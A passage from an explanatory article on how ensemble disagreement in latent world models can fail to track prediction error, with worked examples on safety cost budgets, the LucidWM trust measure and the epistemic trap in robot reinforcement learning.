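At step 50, the models predict with almost no uncertainty that the robot is back on safe floor. Their predictions of how a robot there would move may even be accurate. Disagreement among the models measures uncertainty about the next step from the imagined state, not whether the robot could be in that state.

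For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts physical states directly, on a similar cheetah task. Starting from an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable, with high error and high disagreement, so disagreement did indicate the failure. They call the map analysis qualitative, describe its results as observations, not definitive findings, and leave a formal account of the attractor to future work. The evidence that disagreement does not always track error is stronger, because they measured both over many rollouts.

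*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found that ensemble disagreement in the four-legged robot's physical-state model ranked errors correctly but understated their size, even for a single step.

A smaller study suggests that a latent model can also lose information about a specific hazard. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a classifier to detect obstacles from the latent state of a simulated car. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a state with an obstacle above one without, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.85 with camera images and fell to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 on the same test. The car avoided all 28 obstacles when given their coordinates and none when it relied on its model.

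The test used a single trained model. The classifier had learned only from states corrected by images, so part of its decline may come from the change in input. Disagreement isn't meant to detect obstacles. The test shows that disagreement didn't distinguish dangerous futures from clear ones, but it doesn't show whether disagreement rose as the information faded.

### Consequences for a safety budget

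These results suggest that a safety bound based on latent disagreement could be too low. This is an inference, because Berger and colleagues measured rewards and physical error but did not measure safety costs or test ActSafe.

Suppose our robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends more than 1.5 m from the middle of the floor, and its budget is 25. It actually stays on the patch for all 50 steps, for a total cost of 50, but the model predicts that it leaves after three steps, for a cost of 3. The disagreement over the whole rollout adds up to about 1 m, so an ActSafe-style bound for images is $3+\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$ the bound is 13, which is under the budget, so the robot accepts the policy.

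The bound covers the true cost only if $\lambda$ is at least 47. If the run lasts 100 steps, $\lambda$ has to be at least 97, because the true cost doubles while the total disagreement hardly changes. The penalty on the few uncertain steps at the start has to be large enough to cover the cost of all the later steps.

The proof by As and colleagues accounts for long predictions by multiplying the uncertainty at each step by the episode length and the highest possible cost per step, among other factors. For an episode of 1,000 steps with costs of up to 1, those two factors multiply to 1,000. But the image-based version uses a tuned $\lambda$, which may be high enough for one task and too low for another with longer episodes or rarer dangers.

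Predicted costs would be too low if rollouts drift towards safe states, which a careful agent visits most. They could also be too high, because ActSafe's warm-up has no penalty for violations and so makes some unsafe states familiar, and rollouts could drift towards those instead.

In UNISafe, Seo and colleagues count high uncertainty as a failure, so an early peak in disagreement can rule out a path even if disagreement falls later. This would help with unfamiliar starts, but not with familiar ones, where disagreement stayed low throughout while the error grew.

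### Why these methods can still meet their budgets

ActSafe mostly stayed within its budget in the image-based tests, as did SOOPER in its pole task. As and colleagues estimated each policy's cost from 50 episodes in the simulator, so these results show how the policies behaved, not whether the predicted bounds were valid. The results are therefore compatible with Berger and colleagues' findings.

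An agent can also behave well despite poor long predictions. While it acts, a new image corrects its internal state at every step, so errors don't build up as they do in an imagined rollout. Training rollouts are often short, too. The four models that Wen and colleagues tested, described below, use rollouts of only 15 or 16 steps. In the first table, an error that could reach 11.6 m after 50 steps is at most 32 cm after 15. A learned value function estimates the rewards after the rollout ends, but it learns from the same imagined rollouts and can inherit their bias.

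Real episodes also help correct the model. If a policy incurs more cost than the model predicted, its data go into the next round of training. This helps to keep the average cost under control over many episodes, but the correction comes only after the robot has made the mistake. That is acceptable under a cost budget of 25 per episode but not under one that allows no falls.

### Carrying doubt through a rollout

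A robot can check its model as it moves. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the latent state predicted for each moment with the one inferred from the new image, and becomes more cautious as the gap grows. This check is only possible once the image has arrived. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) makes the same point about decoders, which turn a latent state into a prediction whose error can only be measured against the observation that followed. To reject a route in advance, the robot has to detect likely errors from the rollout itself.

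Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose one for models whose latent variables each take one of a fixed number of values, or classes. Their Lucid World Model, LucidWM, outputs an amount of evidence for each class. If $S$ is the total evidence and $W$ a constant, usually 2, the doubt about a transition is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

Suppose the agent has tried an action in some state eight times, and the next latent value fell into the first of three classes six times, the second twice and the third never. The ideal doubt is $2/10=0.2$. For an action it has never tried in that state, the doubt is 1, even if it has often visited the state and often tried the action elsewhere. DreamerV3 instead mixes 1% of uniform probability into every prediction, which would be the ideal doubt if every transition had 198 examples.

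Fitting the data cannot determine $S$, because different values of $S$ can give the same prediction. The evidential networks in the previous section have a related problem. LucidWM adds a penalty that lowers the evidence wherever the data don't support it. Wen and colleagues prove that this gives sensible uncertainty estimates if every state-action pair has its own evidence. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which share weights across pairs, so the support for using the penalty with them is experimental.

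The doubts then combine along the rollout. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ as the smallest possible doubt, the trust in step $k$ and in the rollout up to step $n$ are

$$\tau_k=\frac{1-u_k}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad C_n=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\tau_k$$

Suppose a rollout has an uncertainty of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 elsewhere. Trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, then stays at 0.37 even though uncertainty is low at the later steps. The same rule would still count the early uncertainty about the dark patch after the model predicted that our robot was back on safe floor. Wen and colleagues also considered passing the uncertainty from one imagined state to the next. In a trained cheetah model, this gave the same uncertainty at step 15 as at step 1, so the history was lost.

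During training, LucidWM gives less weight to imagined rewards that follow uncertain steps and relies more on the value function. When it chooses between predicted futures, it multiplies each predicted reward by the trust up to that point.

### Evidence for the Lucid World Model

Wen and colleagues added LucidWM to four existing world models and compared it with seventeen other uncertainty measures across two tests, using eleven of them in each. In one test, they replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and recorded the factor by which each measure increased, where 1 means it did not respond.

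| World model and task | LucidWM's doubt | Latent ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, walker | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| DreamerV3, cheetah | 2.33 | 1.04 |
| DreamerV3, pendulum | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| OC-STORM, walker | 5.62 | 4.18 |
| OC-STORM, cheetah | 4.30 | 2.18 |

LucidWM responded most in all 16 combinations of model and task. Disagreement hardly responded in DreamerV3, which fits the findings of Berger and colleagues, but it responded strongly on two tasks in OC-STORM. OC-STORM uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network, so the weakness may depend on the type of model.

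LucidWM's doubt also raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls by the simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions gave no warning. In another test, the researchers discarded the 20% of imagined steps with the lowest trust. This reduced the average error of the remaining steps by 32% on one task, compared with 19% when they used single-step doubt instead. On three tasks, discarding the latest steps worked about as well as using trust. Among steps equally far into a rollout, discarding those with the lowest trust still reduced the error by 11% on average, so trust contains some information beyond the step count.

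Using trust in predictions to choose actions helped by varying amounts. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this result comes from a single pair of runs. In the survival game Crafter, choosing among predicted futures by trust reduced deaths by about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, over 50 seeds.

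None of these tests used a safety budget, and the estimated uncertainty isn't proportional to the prediction error. During one training run, single-step uncertainty halved while the error fell nearly 25-fold. LucidWM's scoring rule would also need to change for safety. Multiplying an untrusted reward by 0.37 is cautious, but doing the same to an untrusted cost makes a dangerous route look better.

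A safety version could instead assume the highest possible cost $c_{\max}$ wherever trust is missing:

$$\sum_k\gamma^k\big(C_k\,c_k+(1-C_k)\,c_{\max}\big)$$

With $C_k=0.37$, a predicted cost of 0 and a maximum of 1, this rule assigns a cost of 0.63 per step. Wen and colleagues do not propose or test it, and it could be too cautious over long runs. At the average doubt of about 0.10 that they measured late in training, trust falls to roughly a quarter after 15 steps and 1% after 50. Almost every long route would then be rated about as bad as the worst possible one.

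Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates will not be enough. They trace the attractor to how these models learn their latent states and suggest changing the latent dynamics. LucidWM changes both the model's training and its uncertainty estimate, but Wen and colleagues' tests don't show whether it removes the attractor or only gives a better warning of it.

### When the state and the dynamics are both unknown

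An agent can use new images to correct its model's state only if it can interpret them, which is harder when the dynamics have changed too. Suppose our robot ends up to the left of where it expected to be. Either it was wrong about its starting position or one of its wheels is slipping. It needs to know where it started to identify the wheel fault, but it also needs to know how its wheels behave to work out where it started. Banerjee and Goan (2026), in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap*, call this circular problem the epistemic trap.

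In one setting, hiding some of the sensors of a trained agent with memory on the simulated walker reduced its performance by 19%, and changing the dynamics reduced it by 27%. Doing both reduced it by 77%, compared with the 46% expected from adding the separate losses. Only about 13% of the 120 configurations lost clearly more than the sum of the separate losses. The share was 23% with delayed actions and 9% without delays.

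To measure the problem, Banerjee and Goan propose the mutual information between the state $s$ and the dynamics parameters $\theta$ under the agent's current belief:

$$\kappa=I(s;\theta)=H(s)+H(\theta)-H(s,\theta)$$

Suppose the robot knows that either its position estimate or its wheel is wrong, but not both, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Its uncertainty about each is 1 bit, and its uncertainty about the pair is also 1 bit, because learning about one settles the other. So $\kappa$ is 1 bit, and the robot could test the wheel to find out whether its position estimate was right. If the two faults were independent, the uncertainty about the pair would be 2 bits and $\kappa$ would be zero.

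The joint entropy $H(s,\theta)$ is too hard to compute for a real robot, so their practical measure leaves it out and adds estimates of the other two terms. In the example, that sum is 2 bits whether or not the faults are linked, so it measures total uncertainty rather than how closely the two kinds are connected. Their estimate of state uncertainty also comes from the number of hidden sensors and the length of the delay, which the researchers set themselves but a robot with an unexpected fault might not know.

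As a remedy, Banerjee and Goan propose that the agent act to find out what has changed. As $\kappa$ rises, a larger weight on information gain would lead the agent to make diagnostic movements, and its safety budget would shrink. Our robot might stop heading for the door and turn its wheels one at a time. In the walker experiment, high values of the practical measure came before falls in a representative run. However, with both problems present, the measure averaged 0.496, just below the 0.5 meant to trigger the most cautious behaviour.

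The experiment demonstrates the problem but doesn't test the remedy, because the ensemble that estimates the dynamics stays fixed after its initial training and can't learn from the diagnostic movements. Banerjee and Goan suggest adding a second ensemble that keeps learning, but leave open how the safety budget should depend on $\kappa$. Diagnostic movements also carry some risk, because the robot has to make them before it knows which fault it has. It would need a few movements that are safe with either fault, such as turning one wheel slowly while still far from the stairs.
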